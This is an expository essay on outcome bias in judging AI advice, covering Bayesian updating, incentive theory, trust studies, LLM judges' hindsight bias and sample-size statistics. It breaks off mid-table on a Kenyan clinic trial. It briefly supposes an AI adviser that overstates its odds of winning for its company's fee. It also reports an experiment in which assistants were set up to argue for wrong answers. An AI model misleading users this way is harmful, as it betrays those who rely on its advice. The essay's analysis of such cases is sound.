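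The verdict becomes informative when the reviewer's only source for the 80% is the model's own explanation. Suppose users win 80% of the time when the stated reasons are the real ones, and 60% of the time when the model has made up reasons for a conclusion it reached another way. If the two cases start out equally likely, a loss lowers the probability that the stated reasons were real to 33%, and a win raises it to 57%. Running the model again without a supposedly decisive fact would probably be a more direct test. If the recommendation and the stated odds stay the same, that fact probably mattered less than the model's explanation suggested.

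Baron and Hershey count a judgment swayed by the result as biased if the judge has no good reason to disbelieve what they are told about the decision maker's information. Someone reading an AI system's account of its own reasoning may well have good reason to doubt it, and can then give the result more weight without being biased.

A motive to mislead has a similar effect. Suppose the company behind the adviser earns a fee for every case that goes to trial, and its system states an 80% chance of winning whether the true figure is 80% or 40%. A reviewer who reads the 80% estimate still doesn't know the true odds. If both situations are equally common, the original calculation applies again, and a loss lowers the probability that the advice was good from 50% to 25%. If the adviser were honest and accurate, the same written estimate would make the verdict irrelevant to judging the advice.

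A company with such a motive may also choose which results people see. If it advertises a single victory, and would have found one to advertise however poor its advice was, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the victory is no evidence of quality. The same victory would be some evidence to a user who happened to see the case in court.

### Failed forecasts at 99% and 60%

When an adviser states a probability of success, a failure is stronger evidence against the adviser if that probability was high. Suppose one adviser gives a user a 99% chance of winning, another gives a different user a 60% chance, and both users lose. For each adviser, the reviewer considers whether the stated probabilities are accurate, or whether they are meaningless and the adviser's users win half the time.

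Losses occur 1% of the time after accurate 99% forecasts and 50% of the time after meaningless ones, a likelihood ratio of 1/50. The ratio for the 60% forecast is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 4/5. A reviewer who initially thought the forecasts equally likely to be accurate or meaningless should now put the probability that they are accurate at about 2% for the adviser who said 99% and 44% for the one who said 60%. Even a reviewer who was 95% sure beforehand that the forecasts were accurate should fall to about 28% after the failed 99% forecast, but only to 94% after the failed 60% one.

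A confident adviser loses much more credibility when a forecast is wrong than it gains when one is right. If the user with the 99% forecast had won, the ratio would have been 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or just under 2, and a reviewer starting at 50% would have moved to 66%.

A single failed 99% forecast doesn't prove that an adviser is incompetent. Even a well-calibrated adviser will be wrong about ten times in a thousand forecasts made at 99%, and anyone looking for failures can find those ten. A bad forecast can also accompany a good recommendation. If the true chance of winning was 80%, the adviser who said 99% was badly overconfident, but going to trial was still better than settling, because the user needed only a 60% chance of winning to justify it.

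### When the best option is the wrong one to recommend

Some philosophers reject the first premise of the irrelevance argument. They hold that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, whatever anyone knew at the time. On this view, if an adviser recommended the trial and the user lost, the adviser recommended the wrong thing.

The philosopher Frank Jackson presented a well-known case against this view in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). Jill is a physician, and her patient John has a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. She can give him one of three drugs. Drug A will probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

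Jill should obviously give John drug A, even though she knows that one of the other two drugs would turn out better by curing him completely. If the right act is the one that turns out best, she is certain that the only sensible choice is wrong. If a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −10,000, drug A has an expected value of about 90, while B and C each have an expected value of (100 − 10,000) ÷ 2 = −4,950.

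The case also shows a danger in scoring advisers by how often they pick the option that turned out best. An adviser who always recommends drug A would score zero, while one who always recommends drug B would pick the best option for about half of all patients and kill the rest. The score is misleading because it compares each recommendation with a choice that nobody could have identified beforehand. Averaging the patients' actual outcomes avoids this mistake, since drug A does far better on that measure.

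Defenders of the view can reply that "right" has two meanings. The cure was objectively right, and drug A was the rational choice given what Jill knew. This reply is consistent with the irrelevance argument, because people who ask for advice have to act before they learn the result, so they can use only guidance about the rational choice.

It can also be unclear what the objectively right choice was. The philosopher Hajek argues in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals* that objective consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, has very dubious foundations because of what it presupposes about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. When a user settles a lawsuit, the trial never takes place. Its result might have depended on which jurors the court picked and how a witness felt that morning, so there may be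 no single fact about whether the user would have won.

Fred Feldman, who also discusses the case of Jill and John, considers utilitarians who switch to expected utility because nobody can tell in practice which act will have the best consequences. He argues that switching does not answer this objection, because working out expected utilities requires a probability and a value for every relevant result of every option, and people seldom have these. Ex-ante quality may therefore be the right standard for judging advice but hard to apply, and reviewers may have to fall back on results as evidence of it, with the limits already described.

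### Blame and pay

Even if results do not affect the quality of advice, there can be good reasons to let them affect blame or payment. Criminal law often bases punishment partly on results. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, note that the minimum sentence in Oregon is 10 years for attempted aggravated murder and 25 years for murder. Whether the victim survives may depend only on luck. Philosophers disagree about whether luck can make one person more blameworthy than another, a problem they call moral luck, but the argument that results are irrelevant to the quality of advice does not depend on the answer. Two equally careless drivers made equally bad decisions, even if only the one who hit somebody deserves prison.

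Baron and Hershey offer two practical reasons for punishing people more severely when they cause more harm. First, it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Second, even when a court does know, following the general rule may set a clearer precedent for others. Only the first reason treats the result as evidence of a bad decision.

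The economist Bengt Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out how pay should depend on results when an employer cannot see how hard someone works. In his model, a worker chooses an effort *a*, and effort and luck together produce a result *x*. The worker dislikes both effort and risk. If the employer doesn't mind risk, the best pay *s(x)* satisfies:

1 ÷ U′(s(x)) = λ + μ × fₐ(x, a) ÷ f(x, a)

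Here *U′* is how much the worker values a little extra money, which falls as pay rises. *f(x, a)* is the probability of the result given the effort (a probability density if results vary continuously), and *fₐ* is how quickly that probability changes as effort increases. The constant λ sets the general level of pay, and μ, which is positive, sets the strength of the incentive. Pay is therefore higher after results that extra effort would have made more likely than after results it would have made less likely. The ratio *fₐ ÷ f* corresponds to the likelihood ratio in the settlement case, with small changes in effort in place of good and poor advice.

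A drawback of paying for results is that the worker's pay then depends partly on luck. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. An owner who could see the effort would pay a flat 0.25 and ask for an effort of 1. An owner who sees only the running time pays 0.0625 if the machine breaks down at once, 0.25 if it lasts for 0.5 and 0.5625 if it lasts for 1. The repairman then chooses an effort of only 0.5, so the machine lasts half as long on average. Both calculations give the repairman's welfare the same weight.

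Holmstrom also asked when extra information should affect pay. His answer, the informativeness principle, is that another signal can make both sides better off if and only if it reveals something about effort that the result does not. If the owner can find out which part failed, the repairman should be paid more for the same running time when that part was outside his control. Similarly, when a natural disaster destroys a crop, farm workers should bear no more than their agreed share of the risk. Holmstrom's proof used a mathematical shortcut, the first-order approach, which checks only whether small changes in effort would benefit the worker. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition for a signal to have value that also applies where the shortcut may fail.

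The principle gives less support than it first seems to for treating results as evidence of how well a worker did. In Holmstrom's model, as he acknowledges in a footnote, the employer can already predict the worker's effort from the pay scheme. A bad result still lowers the pay, even though the employer knows it was bad luck, because a worker who could count on full pay whenever a failure looked like bad luck would have less reason to make the effort. The scheme has to be fixed beforehand, and a low payment under it is not a judgment that the worker did badly.

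A company could use the same reasoning to offer refunds to users who go to trial on its AI adviser's recommendation and lose. Customers can't see how thoroughly the company tested the system, and having to pay refunds would give it a reason to test more. If a user lost a case that had an 80% chance of success, the refund would not mean that the advice was poor.

Results can also help an evaluator decide which cases to review. Holmstrom points out that employers often save money by investigating only when a result is bad enough, and Baron and Hershey observe that governments seldom set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. A company could likewise re-examine its adviser's reasoning only after losses. A loss would prompt a review without itself lowering the rating of the advice, but the company would miss poor advice that succeeded by luck.

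There is less reason to pay people by results when their effort is visible. Brownback and Kuhn tested whether people then stop judging by results. In their laboratory experiment, one player, the agent, could pay to improve another player's chance of winning a prize. This second player, the principal, saw exactly how much the agent had invested and could then pay to punish the agent. Chance decided the rest, so the principal learned nothing more about the agent's effort from winning or losing.

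Principals who knew the result punished bad luck as heavily as a 1.4-standard-deviation fall in effort. When they had to decide before learning the result, their punishments were twice as responsive to effort. Making payment depend on luck therefore weakened the incentive to work. Agents took advantage of the bias. When they could choose whether principals saw the result before deciding on punishment, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad.

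Disappointment at losing the prize can't be the whole explanation, because uninvolved people punished bad luck just as heavily. Brownback and Kuhn also showed other participants an agent's effort and luck in one round, and gave them an incentive to guess the agent's average effort across all rounds accurately. Bad luck lowered these guesses as much as seeing 0.25 standard deviations less effort did. Some guessers may have expected agents to try less hard after an unlucky round, which would justify part of the difference. A belief that blame should follow results does not explain why luck affected their guesses, because they were estimating effort, not assigning blame.

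## How people and AI judges rate AI advice once the result is known

Experiments on AI advice often show people a result and then measure how much they still trust the adviser. Trust can fall for good or bad reasons. If an AI adviser tells a user that a contract has no exit clause when it has one, the advice was wrong on the evidence, and the user should trust the adviser less. If it recommends going to trial with an 80% chance of winning and the user loses, the advice was sound but unlucky, and the loss alone is no reason to trust the adviser less.

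An experiment has to vary only luck to isolate outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's did this, but researchers designed most studies of AI advice to answer other questions.

### Wrong answers and the value of feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that provide the clearest recent evidence on wrong advice. Participants first answered 30 hard two-option questions about science, logic and probability, on which students in a trial run had scored only 47%. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers.

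The researchers decided which answer the assistant would argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the correct answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one was right half the time. The fifth conversation tested how far people would follow the assistant after that experience.

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive in this case. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. People could not tell from the conversations alone which assistant was misleading them.

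The experiments do not measure outcome bias, because luck plays no part in whether an answer to a physics question is correct. When the assistant argued for a wrong answer, its advice was already wrong before the feedback revealed it. A wrong answer was also much stronger evidence than a lost trial, which can follow good advice. The helpful assistant never argued for a wrong answer in the first four conversations, so one wrong answer there was enough to show that an assistant was not the helpful one.

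People who received accurate feedback could still be misled. In the fifth conversation, the assistant sometimes argued for a false answer, and assistants with a perfect record until then persuaded people of false answers more often than expected by chance. One participant gave up a correct answer after the assistant had been right in four conversations.

### Forecasts that can miss by luck

A good forecast can still turn out wrong, and studies of forecasting advice usually don't separate bad luck from real mistakes. This matters for research on algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err. Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, trace the idea to experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. By their account, people in those experiments abandoned an algorithm after a single error more quickly than they abandoned a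 human after a comparable error. Later researchers suggested that people find machines' errors more surprising because they expect machines to be almost infallible.

If that explanation is right, the harsher reaction may be partly reasonable. As with the failed 99% forecast, one error is strong evidence against a system that people expected to be right almost every time. Their mistake could then be that they expected too much of the system at first, rather than that they reacted too harshly to the error.

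Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared the effect of seeing results with the effect of seeing explanations. They asked 1,511 people to predict how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. Participants made a first prediction, saw an AI system's prediction, and then revised their own. Some also saw which factors the system relied on, and some found out after each revision what had actually happened. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's prediction:

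weight of advice = (revised prediction − first prediction) ÷ (AI's prediction − first prediction)

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person moved past the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

Seeing results raised people's trust in the AI more, and more reliably, than seeing explanations did. But it made their predictions only modestly more accurate, partly because it led them to overshoot the AI's advice in some cases and go against it in others. When people had followed the AI and its prediction turned out worse than their own first guess, they trusted it less in later rounds and often moved away from its advice.

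Luck alone can produce such a disappointment. Suppose the AI correctly puts every couple's chance of a second date at 70%, and a user's first guess is always 50%. The user's guess will look better than the AI's whenever a couple doesn't want a second date, which happens 30% of the time. Over ten couples, the number that counted towards participants' scores, about 97% of users would see this at least once. Ahn and colleagues did not separate cases like this from cases where the AI had misjudged a couple, so their study can't show how much of the lost trust was outcome bias.

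### Overpriced flights and unwanted topics

Stachowicz and Idzikowska tested how people react to AI and human advisers after bad outcomes. Their 212 participants imagined buying a plane ticket, a winter jacket and shares. In the ticket story, either an AI algorithm or a human expert advised waiting before buying, and every participant read that they had overpaid. Some had followed the advice and seen the price rise, which made the advice look wrong. Others had ignored it, bought at once and then seen the price fall, which made the advice look right.

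The largest effect in the study was on participants' willingness to use the adviser again, which was much higher when its advice had proved right. Disappointment about overpaying cannot fully explain this, because participants overpaid in both versions. But, as Stachowicz and Idzikowska acknowledge, the advice always proved wrong when participants followed it, so they cannot say whether the effect came from following the advice or from its being wrong. People may also be reluctant to return to an adviser that has cost them money, regardless of how good its forecasts are.

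The stories gave no odds, so participants could not know whether the advice to wait had been sound, and some change in their willingness to return was reasonable. For example, if a skilled forecaster is right 70% of the time and an unskilled one 50%, and both kinds are equally common, a correct forecast raises the probability that the adviser is skilled from 50% to 58%, and a wrong one lowers it to about 38%. Without the odds, nobody can say how much of the difference in participants' answers went beyond what the evidence supported.

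The study has other limitations. The situations were hypothetical, and the researchers excluded 154 of the 366 people they recruited, mostly young adults, for reasons such as leaving the survey unfinished or completing it too quickly. The scales for regret and disappointment were also unreliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the questions in a scale agree, ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, below the 0.7 that researchers often look for. This weakens the findings about emotions more than the finding about reusing the adviser, which came from a separate question.

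In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues ran a field experiment at a German university with 329 students in 39 courses who needed topics for presentations or projects. The students entered their preferences in an online tool. Lecturers then announced who would get which topic and said that either an AI system or a human lecturer had decided, although the allocation process was the same in both cases. In some courses, the students also heard that the process was fair.

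Students' views of the process were strongly associated with how favourable they found their own topic. Neither the label nor the message about fairness affected how fair they found the process, how much they trusted it or how they felt about it. A statistical analysis found evidence against these effects, rather than merely failing to detect them.

Students may receive a topic they don't want because of bad luck, if their classmates happen to want the same topics they do. If five students rank the same topic first and only one can have it, any procedure will disappoint four of them. The study therefore comes closer to isolating luck than most research in this area, although it is about allocations rather than advice.

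However, Esch and colleagues asked students how favourable their result was rather than assigning favourable and unfavourable results at random, so a student who already distrusted the process may have rated the same topic as less favourable. Being assigned an unwelcome topic can also be some evidence that a procedure gives too little weight to students' preferences. Satisfaction, one of the emotional responses in the study, ought to depend on the result.

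### Whether people punish AI more than humans

These newer studies do not find that people punish AI more than humans for the same bad result. Stachowicz and Idzikowska predicted that participants who had followed wrong advice would be less willing to reuse an algorithm than a human expert, but their data did not support the prediction. Participants were more willing to reuse the human expert overall, but this was a general preference rather than a reaction to failure. In the university experiment, students responded similarly whether they believed an AI system or a lecturer had chosen their topic.

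Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers in their fourth experiment. Participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. They relied more on advisers with consistently correct records than on those with mixed records, and this difference was larger for AI. Participants may have penalized AI advisers more for a mixed record, which would fit the older findings on algorithm aversion. But any such penalty was for wrong answers to questions that had correct ones, so it is weak evidence of how people treat an AI adviser that was merely unlucky.

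No published experiment appears to hold the quality of AI advice fixed, vary only luck and ask people to rate the advice, so aversion to unlucky AI remains largely untested. The equivalent test with human decision makers is easy to run. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, included the heart operation scenario from Baron and Hershey's first study. Respondents rated the physician's decision 1.66 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died.

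Researchers could adapt the settlement case in the same way. Every participant would read that the chance of winning was 80%, that this figure was correct and that the adviser recommended a trial. Half would read that the adviser was an AI system and half that it was a lawyer. Within each group, half would read that the user won and half that the user lost. A larger gap in ratings between wins and losses for the AI system would show that people hold bad luck against AI more than against humans.

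The experiment should also measure whether people would follow the adviser again, because ratings and behaviour can differ. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with an AI chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donation decisions did not differ across the three groups.

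### Bad luck in lessons that AI models write

The closest existing experiment uses AI models instead of human participants. Some AI agents write themselves short lessons after each task and read them before the next one. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) used 11 language models and 256 invented tasks to test whether a chance failure can turn into a misleading lesson.

Each task had two interchangeable tools and a log of how often each had worked. In one example, an agent had to export sales records. One tool had worked in 202 of its last 240 runs (84%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60%). A model read an account of a previous run in which an agent chose the tool with the better record, but the tool failed because of a temporary error. The model then wrote a lesson from that run.

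A fresh session of the same model then received the full log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. The better tool still had a clear advantage in the log. One more failure in the sample task would lower its success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%. Other sessions received the same log and failure, but an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

The models chose the worse tool in 0.4% of cases when given the irrelevant note and in 11.6% when given the lesson from the failed run. The rate was also 0.4% when the lesson came from a run in which the better tool had succeeded, even though the models were still told that the latest run had failed. The lesson from the failure had almost no effect when the models were told that the latest run had succeeded, so the harm came from the lesson and the reported failure together.

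Switching to the worse tool was clearly a mistake in only half of the tasks. In those tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, so a recent failure gave no reason to expect another. Nakayashiki estimated the effect of the failure lesson there at about 4 percentage points. The estimate was about 18 points in the other half, where the log had no information on whether failures were independent and a recent one could have been a sign of a continuing fault.

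Good luck did not have a similar effect. When an agent had chosen the worse tool and happened to succeed, the models chose that tool next time in 0.4% of cases with the resulting lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. They mostly went back to the log and picked the better tool, whereas Otto worries that people repeat poor decisions that happened to succeed. The comparison between good and bad luck is imperfect because the scripted agent gave a reason only for its good choices.

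The models also differed widely. Six of the 11 clearly let bad luck affect their next choice, and the rate reached 39% for Qwen 3.8 Max. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a run with the better one, whether that run had succeeded or failed. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described a failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". In three other lessons that Nakayashiki examined, models that did switch advised trying the other tool if an error occurred during a run. In the next session, they applied this advice to their first choice of tool, before anything had gone wrong.

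### Hindsight in language models

Nakayashiki measured choices rather than ratings, so the results do not directly show how an LLM judge (a large language model that scores an AI system's output) would rate advice that turned out badly by chance. Tests of hindsight bias are more relevant. In a 2024 replication of a study on legal responsibility, cited by Nakayashiki, language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did, though those models are now well out of date.

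Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift with clinical records. Models' judgments changed when they saw a patient's complete timeline, including what happened later. Later events can reveal something about a patient's earlier condition, so the shift is a problem mainly when the evaluator wants to know what a physician or an AI adviser should have concluded at the time.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, designed a test that separates these uses of a result. It covers 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. In separate conversations, a model does one of the following:

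- estimates how likely a consequence is, without knowing what happened
- learns what happened and estimates how likely it had seemed beforehand
- learns what happened and makes the same estimate, with an instruction to set the result aside and judge from the situation alone
- learns what happened and says how likely it is that it happened, where the right answer is close to 100%.

The difference between the instructed estimate and the uninformed one, averaged over both results, measures how much hindsight remains. Comparing the informed estimates with and without the instruction shows how much the instruction helps. Suppose a model's estimate is 40% without the result, 55% with it, and 50% with the result and an instruction to ignore it. The instruction has then removed 5 of the 15 points of hindsight. Each estimate comes from a separate conversation, so the model can't simply repeat its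 earlier answer.

Jhang also tested whether asking a model for five weighted estimates instead of one would improve its judgments on several kinds of task. Of 45 preregistered tests, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful. That effect was an increase in error when gpt-oss-120b judged how likely an event was after learning that it had happened.

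Broader tests of bias can miss outcome bias. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models and found answers consistent with bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. The eight biases they studied included anchoring and framing but neither hindsight bias nor outcome bias, so a good score on such a test is no evidence that a model can fairly judge sound advice that turned out badly.

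### Telling a model to ignore the result

One possible remedy is to add a sentence to the judge's instructions. Nakayashiki tested a similar one by adding a note when models wrote their lessons. The note told them to consider whether the decision was sound given what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a change only if it wasn't. This lowered the rate of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%.

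Another version used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1%. The table gives the rate under each instruction, to the nearest whole percentage, for the six models whose later choices had clearly been affected by bad luck. With the irrelevant note, five of these models never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, and Qwen 3.8 Max did so in about 4% of cases.

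| Model | Standard instruction | With note to judge the decision | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39% | 33% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 11% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 2% | 6% |

The note eliminated the problem for Gemini 3.8 Flash but made little difference to Qwen 3.8 Max or Kimi K3, and neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. An instruction that works with one model may fail with another, so evaluators should test it on the model they plan to use.

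The neutral instruction may have worked better on average because the standard one asks the model to think about why a failed run failed, which suggests that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation separately. If so, a company that asks an LLM judge "What was wrong with this advice?" after every lost case will tend to be given a fault even when there was none. It would do better to ask the same question after both wins and losses.

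Both remedies may have a drawback, since a model that has learned to disregard single failures might be slower to notice when a tool has really broken. Nobody knows yet whether this would happen, because all the failures in the experiment were temporary and the right response was always to keep using the better tool.

Warnings have also failed against a related bias, in which LLM judges can be swayed by seeing the score an earlier evaluation gave the same work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced this effect, though the researchers tried them on only one combination of model and task. A lost lawsuit is a different kind of information from an earlier score, but both can influence a judge who has been told to reach an independent view.

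A safer approach is to hide the result from the judge. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI models as long-term personal assistants, partly does this. Two AI reviewers work separately on records that leave out the assistant's identity, its previous scores and the label for the final outcome. A program adds the outcome data only after the reviewers have submitted their judgments. The reviewers still see actions that failed along the way, so they know something about how things went.

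Removing the result from the record may not prevent outcome bias if the model learned the result in training. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues tested models on tasks such as predicting share prices as of a given date. Even when told to use nothing from after that date, the models often relied on later events they had learned about in training. An LLM judge reviewing advice about a well-known company or court case could likewise rely on a result it learned in training, even if the evaluator had deleted every mention of it.

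## How many results it takes to average out luck

A single result is weak evidence about an adviser, but a company whose AI system has advised hundreds of users can average their results. Good and bad luck then partly cancel out, but halving the error in the average takes four times as many results.

### The square-root law

Suppose an adviser sends users to trial only when they have an 80% chance of winning. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so that the average result is 0.8. A winner's luck is then 0.2 and a loser's is −0.8. Luck averages zero across users, so statisticians measure its typical size by squaring it first. The average square is the variance:

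0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

The square root of the variance, 0.4, is the standard deviation, the typical size of the luck in one result.

Now add up the results of two users whose luck is *a* and *b*. The square of their combined luck is *a² + b² + 2ab*. If the cases are independent, *b* averages zero whatever *a* turns out to be, so the last term averages zero and the two variances simply add up. The total of *n* results therefore has a variance of *n* × 0.16 and a standard deviation of √*n* × 0.4. Dividing the total by *n* gives the average result, whose typical error is

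0.4 × √n ÷ n = 0.4 ÷ √n

This typical error is called the standard error, and it is 4 percentage points for 100 users, 2 for 400 and about 1.3 for 1,000. An observed average falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so 100 users with an 80% chance each will usually win between 72 and 88 cases. The range is wider if the same chance event affects many cases, for instance when one court ruling decides them.

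### Comparing two success rates

When an evaluator compares two advisers, luck affects both success rates. A result with success rate *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is the 0.16 above when *p* is 0.8. With *n* results for each adviser, the standard error of the difference is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n)

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. This is called a 5% two-sided test because two equally good advisers will appear to differ 5% of the time, counting false alarms in either direction.

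The evaluator also wants a good chance of noticing a real difference. That chance is the study's statistical power. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, luck will push the observed one below the threshold half the time, so the power is only 50%. To reach 80%, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for *n* gives the number of results needed per adviser:

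n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms, the 0.84 sets the power, the term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and *p₁ − p₂* is the difference the evaluator hopes to detect. Because that difference is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many results.

| Success rates | Results needed per adviser | Time needed at one result per adviser per week |
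|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 20 | 5 months |
| 70% and 50% | 90 | under 2 years |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 7 years |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 | 30 years |
| 51% and 50% | 39,000 | 750 years |

These are approximations, and the first row is the roughest because it involves so few results. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, uses a slightly different formula that gives 93 instead of 90 for the second row. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more results.

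With a thousand results per adviser, an evaluator could usually detect a difference of about 6 points near a success rate of 50%. A company with only 25 results per adviser would detect the difference between success rates of 70% and 50% about 31% of the time. Any statistically significant difference it did find would be at least about 27 points, well above the true difference of 20.

### Money and other continuous results

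Results such as profits or damages vary in size, so the evaluator compares averages instead of success rates. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the corresponding formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) ÷ (μ₁ − μ₂)²

Here *μ₁* and *μ₂* are the true average results under the two advisers, and *σ₁* and *σ₂* are the standard deviations of individual results. Suppose users' awards have a standard deviation of 40,000 under either adviser, and one adviser earns its users 4,000 more on average. That gain is well worth having, but it is only a tenth of a standard deviation, so the evaluator needs about 1,570 results per adviser to detect it.

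### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

These formulas fix the number of results in advance. An evaluator who instead checks an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant difference, gets a false alarm about 14% of the time. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a test that allows a check after every result.

Suppose an evaluator knows that an adviser's users win either 70% or 50% of the time and wants to find out which. The evaluator starts with a likelihood ratio of 1. Each win multiplies it by 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4, and each loss by 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. To keep both kinds of error at about 5%, the evaluator concludes that the rate is 70% once the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, or that it is 50% once the ratio falls to 1/19. Nine straight wins or six straight losses at the start would end the test.

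Taking logarithms makes the test's average length easy to estimate, because it turns multiplication into addition. If the true rate is 70%, each result adds an average of 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.082 to the logarithm of the ratio. That logarithm ends near +2.94 (ln 19) in 95% of tests and near −2.94 in the other 5%, so its average final value is about 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.082 gives about 32 results. The true average is slightly higher because the final result usually pushes the ratio past the threshold.

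A test of the same question with a fixed number of results and the same error rates would need about 62, so checking as results come in saves roughly half. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer results on average than this sequential one to decide between two simple hypotheses. The 90 results per adviser in the table are for a harder question, in which the evaluator doesn't know either adviser's success rate.

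The saving depends on having the right two hypotheses. If the adviser's true success rate is 60%, the test takes about 50 results on average and is about equally likely to favor either hypothesis. Even with the right hypotheses, small differences take many results to detect. Distinguishing a 55% success rate from 50% takes about 530 on average. Slow results also reduce the benefit. If each lawsuit takes a year, the company may have advised hundreds more users by the time the first 32 verdicts arrive.

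### When users ignore the advice

Users who ignore an adviser get the same results they would have got without it. Including them shrinks the difference between the two groups, and the number of results needed grows with the square of that shrinkage:

results needed = results needed if everyone follows the advice ÷ (share who follow it)²

If only half of users follow the advice, a study needs about four times as many results as it would if everyone followed it, and if a tenth do, it needs about a hundred times as many. For example, suppose users succeed 70% of the time if they follow an AI adviser and 50% of the time otherwise. When only half follow it, the advised group's success rate is 60%, and the number of results needed per group rises from 90 to about 385. This is slightly more than fourfold because the variance changes too.

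People who follow advice may also be more careful, richer or less desperate than those who don't. If a trial left out the users who ignored the advice and compared the rest with everyone in the other group, the effects of those differences would be attributed to the adviser. Trials therefore usually compare everyone who was offered the advice with everyone who wasn't. A company can use this comparison to measure what offering the adviser achieves, but good advice can look weak when few people use it.

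The same calculation applies when two advisers usually agree. If they disagree in only one case in five, any difference between their overall success rates is a fifth of the difference in those cases, so detecting it takes about 25 times as many results.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI tool called AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for serious concerns. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool.

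They measured the tool's benefit in two ways. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The records contained the patient's history, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, but not how the patient felt afterwards. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit and asked whether they were feeling better.

The table compares the two measures for the main part of the study. The rates of rated errors are calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits per avoided error that Korom and colleagues report. The last column is calculated with the formula for two success rates, assuming that visits are independent.

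| Measure | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Needed per group to detect this difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment error, rated by physicians | 57% | 49% | 750 visits |
| Diagnostic error, rated by physicians | 35% | 29% | 1,100 visits |
| Patient not feeling better | 4.3% | 3.8% | 24,000 patients |

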